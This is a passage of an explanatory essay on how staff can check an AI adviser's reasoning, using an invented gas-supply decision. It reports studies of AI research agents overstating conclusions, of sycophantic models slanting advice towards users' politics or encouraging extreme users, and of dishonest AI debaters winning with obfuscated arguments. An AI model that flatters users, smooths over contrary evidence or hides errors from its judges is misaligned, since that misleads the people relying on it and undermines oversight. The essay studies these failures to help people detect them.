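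One of the authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, a public record of where the paper's data came from, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data only for the second pilot study. The fourth says he doesn't know.

### Conclusions stronger than their sources

An AI that summarises mixed evidence too confidently can create a false impression without trying to deceive. This is claim smoothing, and *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures how often it happens. The researchers had seven AI systems write reports on research questions from four datasets, then put each report through five steps.

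1. A model picked out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with their hedges and conditions.
2. A *support agent* read the documents the report cited and copied out passages that supported each conclusion.
3. A *skeptic agent* searched the same documents for passages that contradicted, limited or qualified it.
4. Models grouped the passages by topic, so that evidence for and against the same point appeared together.
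5. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored each conclusion from 1 to 5.

The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Change something important, such as its scope or certainty |
| 4 | Narrow it substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace it |

Singha Roy and colleagues count a conclusion as materially misleading if it scores 3 or more. On every dataset, at least 22% of each system's conclusions scored that high, but the rates differed greatly between systems. The table gives each system's lowest and highest rates across the four datasets. QUEST and DR Tulu are open research systems, and the others are commercial.

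| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Conclusions scoring 4 or more | Cited pages the system opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 16–30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 1–4% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% | 29–74% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% | Under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | Not available |

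One of Gemini's reports concluded that combining satellite navigation with motion sensors and laser mapping "ensures" that a fake GPS signal can't mislead a self-driving car. The sources showed that the combination often detects fake signals but sometimes fails. Other conclusions joined separate findings into claims that no source had tested. In the gas case, an adviser might read that stocks are low and that the supplier has reopened the contract, then write that the supplier is exploiting the low stocks.

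Smoothing was greater when the system was asked which of two approaches was more promising, apparently because it dropped qualifications to justify a choice. The prime minister should expect the same problem when asking "Should we buy the storage or not?" because that question also calls for a choice.

Most of the systems rarely opened the pages they cited. On the largest dataset, Luna worked mainly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, and 45 of its 65 reports opened no cited page. An extract that short can easily omit a study's exceptions. The Claude figures count only full pages that the models fetched, and their search tool may have given them more text that the researchers couldn't see. Even a system that opens a page may not see all of it. When QUEST visits a page, a separate model reads it and returns only an extract chosen to suit QUEST's stated goal.

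Singha Roy and colleagues then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited, and told them to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements, and avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The prime minister's staff can easily provide both the documents and the instructions, and either one alone helped much less.

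### How far to trust the judge

All these percentages rely on GPT-5's judgment. To test it, two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. GPT-5 gave the same score as the first researcher 56% of the time, about as often as the second researcher did (58%). But the first researcher gave a 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 had scored that high.

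The ranking of the systems is more reliable than the percentages. Older Gemini and Claude models gave higher scores as judges, but they ranked the three sampled systems in the same order as GPT-5 and the first researcher. But GPT-5 may exaggerate the gaps. It scored Gemini's conclusions an average of 1.3 points below Luna's, while the researcher's difference was 0.75. GPT-5 also comes from the same company as the two systems that did best, and it saw only the passages that other models had extracted, so it couldn't account for anything those models missed.

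The questions were requests for surveys of research, and nobody knows whether the rates would be similar for strategic advice. The score also depends only on documents the report cites, so an adviser that cites nothing against its conclusion could score a perfect 1. Singha Roy and colleagues mention an earlier audit, DeepTRACE, which found that research agents give one-sided answers to debated questions.

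### Searching for contrary evidence in the gas case

The staff should start with the adviser's own sources. One person collects the passages that support each main conclusion, and another collects those that count against it. They might find that the adviser cited page 2 of the ministry's cable, where the official says that the supplier has reopened the contract, but left out page 3, where he adds that it did this twice before and kept deliveries going both times. The staff would then need to reconsider the claim that "the supplier will probably cut deliveries", rather than just add a caveat.

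They can give these passages back to the adviser and ask it to revise. In the smoothing study, GPT-5 again judged the reports, this time on expert-written criteria. Revising with the collected evidence raised Luna's reports by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12. Revising with the collected evidence worked at least as well as revising with the full documents, which were five to ten times as long.

Next, the staff search beyond those sources. It helps to ask what evidence would exist if the conclusion were wrong. A supplier that only wanted a better price would probably keep booking pipeline capacity, signing new customers and borrowing against future sales. If the staff searched for its recent borrowing, they would find the loan agreement.

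They should include material that the adviser may have been unable to read. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, a researcher's post about an experiment on Japanese politics, argues that AI relies on distorted information because many news organisations block the programs that collect text for it, while some campaign websites stay open and models treat their claims as neutral data. In the gas case, the supplier's press releases may be free to read, while critical coverage of them in trade journals requires a subscription.

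A search that finds nothing is only partly reassuring. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an important contrary document exists, and the staff would find it 60% of the time if it did. Finding nothing lowers the chance that it exists to about 15%. The staff can estimate how good their search is by checking whether it finds relevant documents they already know about.

Finally, they ask a separate adviser for the best case against buying. An adviser that knows of the loan agreement has strong reason to mention it. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between advisers can reduce the reader's need for knowledge and scepticism if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Otherwise, she may need both competition and scepticism. Two AI models with the same training data and search results may miss the same document even when the staff tell them to argue opposite sides.

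An AI told to argue against buying the storage will produce an argument however strong the case for buying is, so a fluent argument from it is not evidence against the purchase. The staff should ask for documents they can check, and change their estimate only if those documents fit one explanation of the supplier's behaviour better than another.

### Advice that follows the reader's politics

An adviser may choose its evidence to suit the reader, as human persuaders already do. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigners that use what they know of each person's preferences to decide what to reveal. The paper shows that both sides can benefit, and a reader may well prefer to hear about what matters to her.

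With AI, the problem is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) traces it to training, in which people rank a model's answers and tend to prefer agreeable ones. It also cites research finding that a political persona that developers write into a model's instructions affects its answers more than the choice of model does.

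*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that has more information than its user and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off she feels. The AI therefore shifts its advice towards what she would like to believe. A user who doesn't realise this mistakes the shift for information, so her politics distort her view of the facts.

A sophisticated user can correct for the predictable part of the shift, but she still learns less because the advice responds less to the facts. She can easily correct for an adviser that always adds 10 points to the chance of a cut. But if its answer falls between 50% and 55% both when the evidence points to 30% and when it points to 70%, she can't recover much of that evidence. In the model, greater sophistication helps users interpret the advice but can make the advice worse. Users who know more about the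 subject get more informative advice with less political slant.

Egorov and Sonin find that distortion is worst when a user's hopes and beliefs conflict, rather than when they agree, as in an echo chamber. A prime minister who expects a cut but badly wants to save the 2 billion is at greater risk of distorted advice than one who wants to save the money and already thinks a cut unlikely. The result concerns an idealised AI, so it is worth testing but doesn't necessarily describe any real model.

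### How sycophancy affects decisions

Experiments confirm that current models favour arguments for what the user already thinks, but the effect on decisions is less clear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks drawn from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Each person said which way they leaned, and some then talked to an AI before choosing. Overall, the AI gave 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it.

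Even so, talking to the AI brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. It also made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected the AI to push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI's useful information outweighed its bias. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened the effect, which suggests that the bias still mattered. They also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, which were about as sycophantic on average, with no clear rise over time.

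Studies of politics are less reassuring. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments on Reddit's largest political forum. After ChatGPT's release, liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative. Wang and colleagues link this shift to AI-written comments that echo the original post. *AI Pandering*, a study in which ChatGPT talked to invented users with different politics, found that ChatGPT accommodated users with extreme views the most. The accommodation began quickly and sometimes led ChatGPT to encourage users to act on those views. A repeat of the analysis used Grok.

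These results don't necessarily conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann measured private choices in which people wanted to do well, while Reddit users write in public and may want support for their side. A prime minister can have both motives, because she wants to avoid a gas shortage but may also have promised voters that she would stand up to the supplier. Her staff therefore need to test the adviser with her own question.

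### The changed-preference test

In the *changed-preference test*, the staff vary what the prime minister says she wants and believes, and keep the file the same. Her wishes can properly affect the recommendation, but they shouldn't affect the estimated chance of a cut, because her private hopes don't affect the supplier's plans. The staff ask for the estimate and the recommendation separately, in a fresh conversation for each version, and average several runs. The table gives invented results for the chance of a cut.

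| What she says she believes | She says she wants to buy storage | She says she wants to save the money |
|---|---|---|
| A cut is likely | 58% | 36% |
| A cut is unlikely | 52% | 30% |

Her stated wish moves the estimate by 22 points and her stated belief by 6. If removing the contract report from the file moves the estimate by only 5 points, her wish affects the adviser's estimate much more than the report does.

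Egorov and Sonin show that varying preferences and beliefs independently can reveal how strongly an AI responds to the facts, even when nobody can change the facts. That suits a real dispute, because the staff can edit the file but can't change the supplier's plans to see whether the advice changes too. But the result depends on their model of what the AI values, so the test could give a misleading answer about an adviser that works differently.

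A stated belief is harder to interpret than a stated wish. The prime minister may know something the adviser doesn't, so a small move towards her view could be reasonable. The test should give her belief without reasons. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes a study in which models agreed with users more often when the prompt included evidence. The staff could run another version in which she gives a weak reason, such as a rumour she heard at a dinner, and see whether the adviser questions it.

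If the estimate stays at 55% in all four versions, the adviser may simply be ignoring the file as well as her wishes, so the staff should also run the changed-premise test.

If the estimate follows her wishes, someone who doesn't know them should write the question. But the adviser may have read her speeches, so neutral wording might not be enough. The staff can also remove the names of the country and its leader from the file, ask again, and compare the two estimates.

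## Accurate reports and wrong judgments in intelligence history

The hypothetical prime minister must decide on gas storage before anyone knows whether the supplier will cut deliveries. Historians of intelligence, however, know how their cases ended and can often read the same reports the analysts read. They can therefore tell which errors a check of the premises would have caught and which it would have missed.

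### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships were carrying large quantities of weapons to Cuba. On 19 September, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Soviet aims, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (CIA, 1962). They correctly reported that the deliveries were strengthening Cuba's air and coastal defences. They concluded that the main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it, and that Soviet nuclear missiles on the island would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

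Sherman Kent ran the office that produced the estimate. In his defence of it, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), he explains how little evidence of missiles there was. Human observers sent more than a thousand reports in the six months before the photographs. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that could relate to strategic missiles, and Kent thought that at most three of those should have caused alarm. None of the three had arrived by 19 September. *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba* (Keeley, 2022) dates the first credible report to 21 September, two days after the estimate.

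Someone checking the estimate's premises would therefore have confirmed most of them. The exception was the statement that the Soviets "evidently recognize" that an offensive base might provoke American military action. It was worded as a report, but Kent's account shows that it was an inference. His analysts knew how angry Americans were about Cuba and estimated that the Soviets must know it too. The conclusion depended on this inference, since *Telegram 77871* (1962), a summary cabled the day before, gives the risk of American intervention as the reason for thinking missiles unlikely. A premise table would have listed the claim as an assumption without a source. This would not have shown that the claim was wrong, but it would have shown how much of the case rested on a guess about what Soviet leaders believed.

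John McCone, the CIA's director, suspected the truth. The State Department's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20* appears to be his reply to the estimate. In it, he suggested that a missile base would give the Soviets something valuable to trade in other disputes, so they might take "an unexpected risk" to get one. He cited no new facts and agreed with the estimate about the deliveries and the danger of war, but he thought the Soviets might consider a base worth that danger.

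The new anti-aircraft missiles were consistent with both Kent's view and McCone's, so confirming that they had arrived did not help decide between the two. The missiles could protect Castro from an invasion, but as the cabled summary acknowledged, they could also stop American planes from detecting whatever came next.

### Kent's defence and mirror-imaging

Kent argues that no method can reliably predict a foreign government's decision from evidence like this. That is reasonable, because if his analysts had put the chance of missiles at 10%, they would expect to be surprised one time in ten. But the estimate's conclusions give no number, so nobody can tell whether they meant 10% or 1%. A president might order more flights over Cuba at 10% but not at 1%.

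His explanation for leaving the estimate alone until mid-October is weaker. His office reopened an estimate only for firm evidence of a significant change, and he thought the late September reports would merely have softened the wording. An office that follows this rule can miss a large change that arrives in small pieces. Suppose the chance of missiles starts at 10%, and three independent reports come in, each twice as likely if the missiles are there as if they aren't. The chance rises to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. An office that compares each report with the original estimate and finds it too weak to matter will still put the chance at 10%.

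Kent adds that policymakers got the new reports anyway, through daily intelligence. A CIA review in the National Security Archive casts some doubt on this. Its writers thought a ban on publishing had prolonged scepticism about the reports "until the eleventh hour", and that without the ban an item on possible missiles could have appeared in late September.

Critics also accused his office of *mirror-imaging*, assuming that other people see a situation and weigh its risks as you would. Kent found this insulting. He wrote that seeing the world through the other side's eyes was the first rule of the job, and he employed people who had spent years studying the Soviet Union. He scorned role-playing as a remedy. One intelligence service had set up a mock Kremlin that included former Communists, who produced perfect Marxist solutions that Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored. The prime minister's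 staff could run into the same problem if they asked an AI to play the supplier's president. The AI might convincingly play a typical autocrat without showing them what this particular president will do.

But Kent's explanation supports the critics more than he admits. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," he wrote. He speculates that the Soviets had watched the United States accept setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos and decided that its resolve was weakening. If so, his analysts were right about how their own country would react and wrong to think that the Soviets knew this. Kent says this gave the estimate a kind of validation after the event, which is a strange claim because the estimate was supposed to predict what the Soviets would do.

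Kent also knew the usual mental traps well and described them in the same article. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, concludes that "simply being aware of mental traps is not enough".

### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli intelligence had received numerous accurate warnings, including a larger build-up of troops on both fronts than ever before. But its analysts explained the troops in Syria as defensive and those in Egypt as part of an exercise. On 5 October they still rated the chance of war as low, or "lower than low".

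Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed the failure to foresee the October 1973 war on a set of beliefs known as "the conception". Analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its air force, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. The commission found that the conception had become obsolete by the time of the war, but analysts went on using it to interpret each new report. Someone who thought an attack possible would see an army massing on the border as strong evidence of one, but someone who had ruled it out would see an unusually big exercise.

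The staff can guard against this by dating each assumption in the premise table and giving it a signpost, an event that would call for rechecking it, as in assumption-based planning. "The supplier needs our money too much to cut us off" might be a good assumption while the importer is the supplier's largest customer. If the supplier opens a pipeline to another buyer, the staff needs to recheck the assumption, even though no new document contradicts it.

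The conception also discouraged the search for better evidence. The commission found that the director of military intelligence, Eliyahu Ze'ira, had other measures that might have revealed important information. He was too cautious to use them because he was confident that war wasn't coming. Confidence in a wrong answer can make it last, because people who are already sure see no point in collecting the evidence that might correct them.

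The army had based its defence plans on a second judgment, Ze'ira's assurance that he could always give enough warning to call up the reserves. The commission found no grounds for this assurance. The army relied on it so completely that nobody had prepared a detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone.

The army's two apparent protections, the judgment that war was unlikely and the expectation of a warning if it came, both relied on the same analysts and the same beliefs. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance of war and a 5% chance that the analysts miss the preparations for it. If these are independent, the chance of a surprise attack is 0.5%. If the analysts' confidence in peace leads them to explain away the preparations half the time, the chance rises to 5%. The prime minister should check advice such as "wait, because we'll see a cut coming" for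 the same weakness by asking who is supposed to see it.

The commission was also troubled that only military intelligence evaluated the evidence, which left the Cabinet with no second assessment to compare. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* criticises the commission for concentrating on officers while sparing politicians, and for leaving out diplomacy. The analysts' beliefs may therefore explain less of the failure than the commission's report suggests.

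Later intelligence chiefs took the lesson seriously. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* reports that Moshe Ya'alon read the whole report when he learned in 1995 that he would get Ze'ira's old job. Aviv Kochavi, who also held the post and went on to command the army until January 2023, published an article on how the failure had influenced him, and warned against organisations that feel satisfied and never doubt themselves.

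### Israel before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led attackers killed nearly 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. The Israeli army released the first results of its inquiries in February 2025 and admitted to a "fundamental misunderstanding" of Hamas that went back decades, according to NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025).

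According to ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, Israeli intelligence found two versions of Hamas's plan to overrun the army division around Gaza and attack Israeli territory: an early one in 2018 and a much more detailed one in May 2022, which it called "Jericho Wall". Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it was a guide to building up Hamas's forces, not something Hamas was about to carry out. They believed that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, was a pragmatist who wanted to avoid a major war, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army report reveals years of misreading Hamas*.

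A check of the document would have found that it was genuine. But some related beliefs were false, and better checks might have exposed them. *Stuck in a 'campaign between wars,' Israel lost sight of its enemy* (Jewish Insider, 2025) reports that after fighting in May 2021, the army wrongly thought it had dealt with Hamas's tunnelling. The belief that Hamas was afraid to fight was harder to test. Hamas seemed restrained, but it would have wanted to seem restrained whether it was frightened or preparing a surprise. The army's inquiry found that Hamas had used deception to encourage the belief.

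Hamas's training was better evidence, because a force that is only collecting ideas has less reason to practise taking over villages and bases. A sergeant in signals intelligence, known publicly as V, made this argument. "It is no longer a plan only on paper," she wrote to senior officers shortly before the attack, in an email quoted by IDA, a US defence research institute. One officer had answered the junior analysts' warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." In October 2026 the head of the army gave V a certificate of appreciation, Fabian reports in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7*.

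Her superiors might have judged the training differently if they had known the plan's history. According to ynet's sources, some who read the plan in the year before the attack did not know that intelligence had found its core in 2018. An idea that Hamas had been developing for five years deserved more attention than a new one. A premise table should therefore record both when a claim first appeared and its latest source.

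The army's planners had also assumed a limit to how bad an attack could be. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) reports that they prepared for Hamas to cross at no more than eight points, and it crossed at more than 60. Anyone who compared Jericho Wall with the eight-point scenario would have seen that the plan was far bigger. That comparison would have shown that the army was unprepared for the plan, but not whether Hamas would try it.

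V's case looks easier in hindsight than it was. Hamas came close to attacking at least twice, in spring 2022 and spring 2023, and Israeli intelligence didn't notice either time. If someone had raised the alarm in April 2023 and Hamas had then held back, the next warning would probably have seemed less believable, even though the alarm was justified.

A panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, reviewed the army's inquiries and reported in November 2025 that the surprise did not come from "a lack of information", according to the news agency JNS. Roni Numa, another retired general, is leading a separate inquiry into Jericho Wall and has reached a similar preliminary view. "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas," he said, according to Israel National News.

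The army now wants to prepare for what its enemies can do and rely less on judgments of what they intend. That removes the premise that failed in all three cases, but Kent had warned against estimates that assume the worst, because leaders either tire of them or panic. It also costs money. In the invented gas case, preparing for whatever the supplier can do would mean buying storage even when the chance of a cut is only 20%, which loses 0.8 billion on average. A government might pay that much to protect against an invasion but not a cold winter.

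### Ukraine in 2022

In the months before February 2022, the US government warned publicly that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, while several allies doubted it. Russia invaded on 24 February. Many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, but the Ukrainians held it, and Russian troops left the area within about six weeks.

Both judgments drew on accurate information about the size and position of Russia's forces. That information was strong evidence that Russia could invade and meant to, but it revealed much less about how well Russian units would fight or how hard Ukrainians would resist.

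Someone scoring American intelligence on the day of the invasion would have given it top marks and had good reason to trust its next judgment, which turned out to be wrong. Predicting a battle and predicting a leader's decision are different skills, as are forecasting parliament's vote and forecasting what the gas supplier will do.

### Iraq in 2002

Ordinary premise checking could have helped much more with the US estimate of October 2002. American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear programme and no stockpiles of the kind the agencies had described.

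Some of the reports were false. Much of the evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from a defector codenamed Curveball, who later admitted making up his story. German intelligence had passed the story on, so American analysts were relying on a man they had hardly met. Tracing the claim to its source would have exposed how weak it was.

Analysts also based judgments on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. Suppose one analyst thinks it 80% likely that a factory makes a banned chemical. A second treats this as settled and judges it 80% likely that the country is adding to its stockpile. A third treats that as settled and judges it 80% likely that the army has received new weapons. The final report gives the likelihood as 80%, but if the conclusion needs all three steps, this chain supports only about 51%.

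Checking citations won't reveal the problem. A staff member who looks up the source for the growing stockpile will find an official assessment that makes the same claim, and mark the claim as confirmed. She has to trace it back to something a person saw, photographed or overheard, and record the uncertainty at every step. Staff need to do the same when an AI adviser cites the invented energy ministry's own past assessments.

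An old assumption also influenced analysts' judgment of Iraq. Iraq had hidden weapons programmes from inspectors in the 1990s, so analysts could take missing evidence as a sign that it was hiding them again. On that reading, no search could count against the conclusion that Iraq had such programmes, because finding nothing would also support it.

### Comparing rival hypotheses

In most of these cases, the evidence fitted more than one explanation, and analysts took it as support for the one they already held. *Analysis of competing hypotheses*, a technique developed at the CIA, is meant to prevent this. The analyst lists the possible explanations, then judges how surprising each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true. Evidence that fits them all equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however much of it there is. The table applies the idea to Cuba as of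 19 September 1962.

| Evidence | If the Soviets only wanted to defend Castro | If they also planned to install nuclear missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-aircraft missiles arriving | Expected | Expected, to keep spy planes away |
| Large deliveries of other weapons | Expected | Expected |
| No credible sighting of nuclear missiles | Expected | Not surprising, if few or none had arrived |
| Soviet caution in earlier crises | Expected | Surprising |

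The first three rows contain nearly all of the reports but do little to distinguish between the explanations. The case against missiles depended on the last row, which comes from history rather than observation of Cuba. An analyst who noticed this might have examined more closely whether past Soviet caution was still a good guide to Soviet behavior.

The table doesn't show how much weight the last row should carry. If an analyst starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely, and Soviet caution is nine times as likely under the first, the chance of missiles falls to 10%. If it is only twice as likely, the chance falls to 33%. Kent and McCone could have filled in the table with the same words and still disagreed, because analysts using the technique must still judge how strong each piece of evidence is.

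Analysts can also consider the right explanation and reject it. Kent's analysts asked whether the Soviets might base missiles in Cuba, and answered no. In September 2023, the Israeli army set up *red teams*, groups whose job is to challenge the accepted view, to question whether Hamas was deterred. According to ynet, they reported at the end of the month and largely agreed that Sinwar did not want a war. A red team from inside the organisation may add little, just as an AI checker may if it has the same blind spots as the adviser. Leaders may also feel safer because someone has officially considered the alternative.

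The method is still worth an afternoon of the staff's time, because it could show them how much of the premise table fits equally well whether the supplier is planning a cut or only wants a better price.

### Why famous failures are a biased sample

These cases show very little about how often true premises lead to wrong conclusions, because people remember them for having gone wrong. If 1,000 estimates had sound premises and 950 of them reached the right conclusion, a book about the other 50 would make carefully checking premises look useless.

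Kent makes the same point in his own defence, writing that his colleagues had judged foreign governments correctly "in hundreds of cases". The agencies produced 50 to 80 of these estimates a year, he says, which would come to 750 to 1,200 over his 15 years in charge. One notorious mistake among so many estimates doesn't show that the office was bad. But Kent was hardly neutral and doesn't count the other mistakes, so his figure can't establish how accurate the office was. Measuring that would require scoring every forecast, including the ones nobody remembers.

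Even a good overall score could mislead the prime minister. Kent explains that analysts do well while a foreign leader behaves normally, but will probably get him wrong "every time" when he does something that seems suicidal and they have no hard evidence of it. Most questions that reach an intelligence service are about leaders behaving normally. If 950 of 1,000 forecasts are of that sort, an office could miss all 50 surprises and still be right 95% of the time. The prime minister is asking about a possible surprise, so she needs the office's record on those 50. She also needs to know how often it predicted surprises that never came, or she might favour an adviser that raises too many false alarms.

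Famous cases prove that a judgment can be wrong even when the reports behind it have passed a check, and they show where to look for the error. But we can't use them to estimate the probability that the adviser's 55% is wrong.

### What changes with an AI adviser

Some causes of these failures may matter less with AI. Kent's office received more material than any one person could read, so a report's fate often depended on whether its first reader believed it. An AI can read a thousand reports without that first round of sorting if its search tools give it the full text. It also has no career to risk by contradicting a general, though a model trained to please its user may defer to the user instead.

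A language model could easily repeat the central error of Kent's analysts, who relied on what the Soviets had done before. The model has learned from a vast record of what people did and what experts said about it. If those experts shared an assumption, the model has probably learned it too. Reading more reports won't correct an assumption that is used to interpret them.

Automation can also remove the people who might notice what an accurate report misses. According to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed, Numa said he was amazed that serious people in some Israeli units had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. A transcript might get every word right and still lose meaning that such a listener would have heard.

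Ze'ira inherited a conception that his department already held, and no one could make him forget it and read the warnings afresh. The staff can do this with an AI adviser by using the changed-premise test, removing the energy ministry's old assessments from the file and leaving the raw reports in. Suppose the adviser gives a 25% chance of a cut with the assessments and 50% without them. The old assessments are then lowering the estimate, and the prime minister should ask what they were based on and whether it is still true. The ministry may have held its view for years because it kept turning out to be right, so she shouldn't simply adopt the 50%.

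## Long arguments whose errors cannot be found

Suppose the prime minister doubts that builders can finish the gas storage in time, and the adviser answers with a schedule of 64 tasks, all of which must finish on time. Her staff check the tasks one by one and find nothing wrong. Then an engineer tells her that nine of the last ten comparable projects finished late. He thinks this one will too, but he can't say which task will cause the delay.

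The engineer may well be right. If all tasks are equally likely to slip, and slip independently, a project that is 90% likely to be late consists of tasks that are each about 96% likely to finish on time. So anyone who examines a single task will probably side with the adviser. AI safety researchers had the same difficulty when they tested a method called AI debate.

### How AI debate works

In *AI debate*, two models argue for different answers to a question, and a person judges which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge unaided.

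Debate lets a judge assess a long argument without following all of it. One model splits its answer into smaller claims, its opponent challenges one of them, and the first model splits that claim again, until they reach one the judge can check. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, gave the podcast AXRP the example of choosing a holiday. One model suggests a destination, and the other objects that the traveller's passport won't be ready. The first replies that paying for a faster passport is still cheaper than flying to the rival destination. The traveller can check that by looking up a few prices.

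Barnes added that winning one debate is evidence for an answer only if the opponent raised the relevant objections. A prime minister who runs a single debate about storage can't be sure the opponent raised them.

### The physics debates

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people play the parts of the models. The debaters argued about physics problems involving an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. They could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves.

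Whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win, the researchers changed the rules. Some debaters dodged questions, so the new rules required both sides to state explicit claims. Others used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so a teammate who hadn't seen the later debate had to explain what the words meant. Others made only true claims that together gave a false impression, so opponents were allowed to challenge the step from the claims to the answer. But the judge still has to decide who is right about that step.

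A dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with a fatal error that neither the opponent nor the judge could locate, and the researchers had no fix for this. Each time the argument was split in half to find the mistake, nobody could tell at the early splits which half contained it.

The evidence for this is informal. Barnes told AXRP that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. The report gives worked examples instead of a success rate, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

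### Why each step can look sound

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows which ones. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no such factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. Her opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he could always tell which half was wrong, he could keep halving the range until he found a factor.

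A judge might learn to distrust that particular argument, since finding factors is known to be much harder than testing for them. Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe. Start with a false claim F and any statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. Then argue:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, F is true.

Exactly one of these two steps is false. It's the first if A is false and the second if A is true. (In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.) The debater can split each step in the same way, which gives four steps, again with exactly one false. After six rounds of splitting there are 64 steps, each with a 1.6% chance of being the false one.

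An honest opponent can only say that each step is 98.4% likely to be true, while the dishonest debater says it is certain. If the judge checks a random step, the dishonest debater will be right 63 times in 64.

Judges can't reject every argument like this, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano partly mapped two honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. On the smallest claims, the two sides' confidence never differed by more than about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is hard for someone who doesn't know physics.

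### How this differs from an ordinary mistake

Suppose instead that the adviser's calculation of avoided losses runs to 64 lines and contains one slip. An analyst who has done the calculation correctly can compare her figure for line 32 with the adviser's. If they match, the slip is after line 32, and if they don't, it is in line 32 or earlier. By halving the remaining lines each time, she can find the slip in six comparisons and then show the prime minister the faulty line. Debate should work well for mistakes like this.

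The engineer knows how such projects usually end, but not whether the trouble will come in the first half of the schedule or the second. Barnes and Christiano think much expert knowledge is like this. Long experience often justifies experts in being 90% confident of something, even when they can't write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

A dishonest critic can exploit this too, by claiming that a sound argument must have a flaw somewhere, and the prime minister would hear the same claim from him as from the honest engineer. She can at least ask him how likely each step is to be wrong. In a deductive argument, the chance that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that each step is wrong. A critic who gives each of 64 steps a 0.1% chance of being wrong therefore can't consistently put the chance of a false conclusion above 6.4%.

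### Prover-estimator debate

*Doubly-efficient debate*, a 2024 method that was an early way around the problem, makes a debater write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win without extraordinary computing power, but the argument may be extremely long.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the debaters examine only part of the argument again, but no longer require the critic to find the error. One model, the *prover*, splits up the claim. The other, the *estimator*, only says how likely each part is to be true. In the invented case, the debate might go like this:

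1. The prover claims that the storage will be ready in time. The estimator gives this a 10% chance.
2. The prover says whether that figure is too high, too low or about right. It says "too low" and splits the schedule into eight groups of eight tasks.
3. The estimator gives each group a 75% chance of finishing on time, and treats the groups as independent. The chance that all eight do is then 10%, which matches its first figure.
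4. If the new figures had implied 30%, the prover would have scored points for correctly saying "too low". Since they match, it scores nothing.
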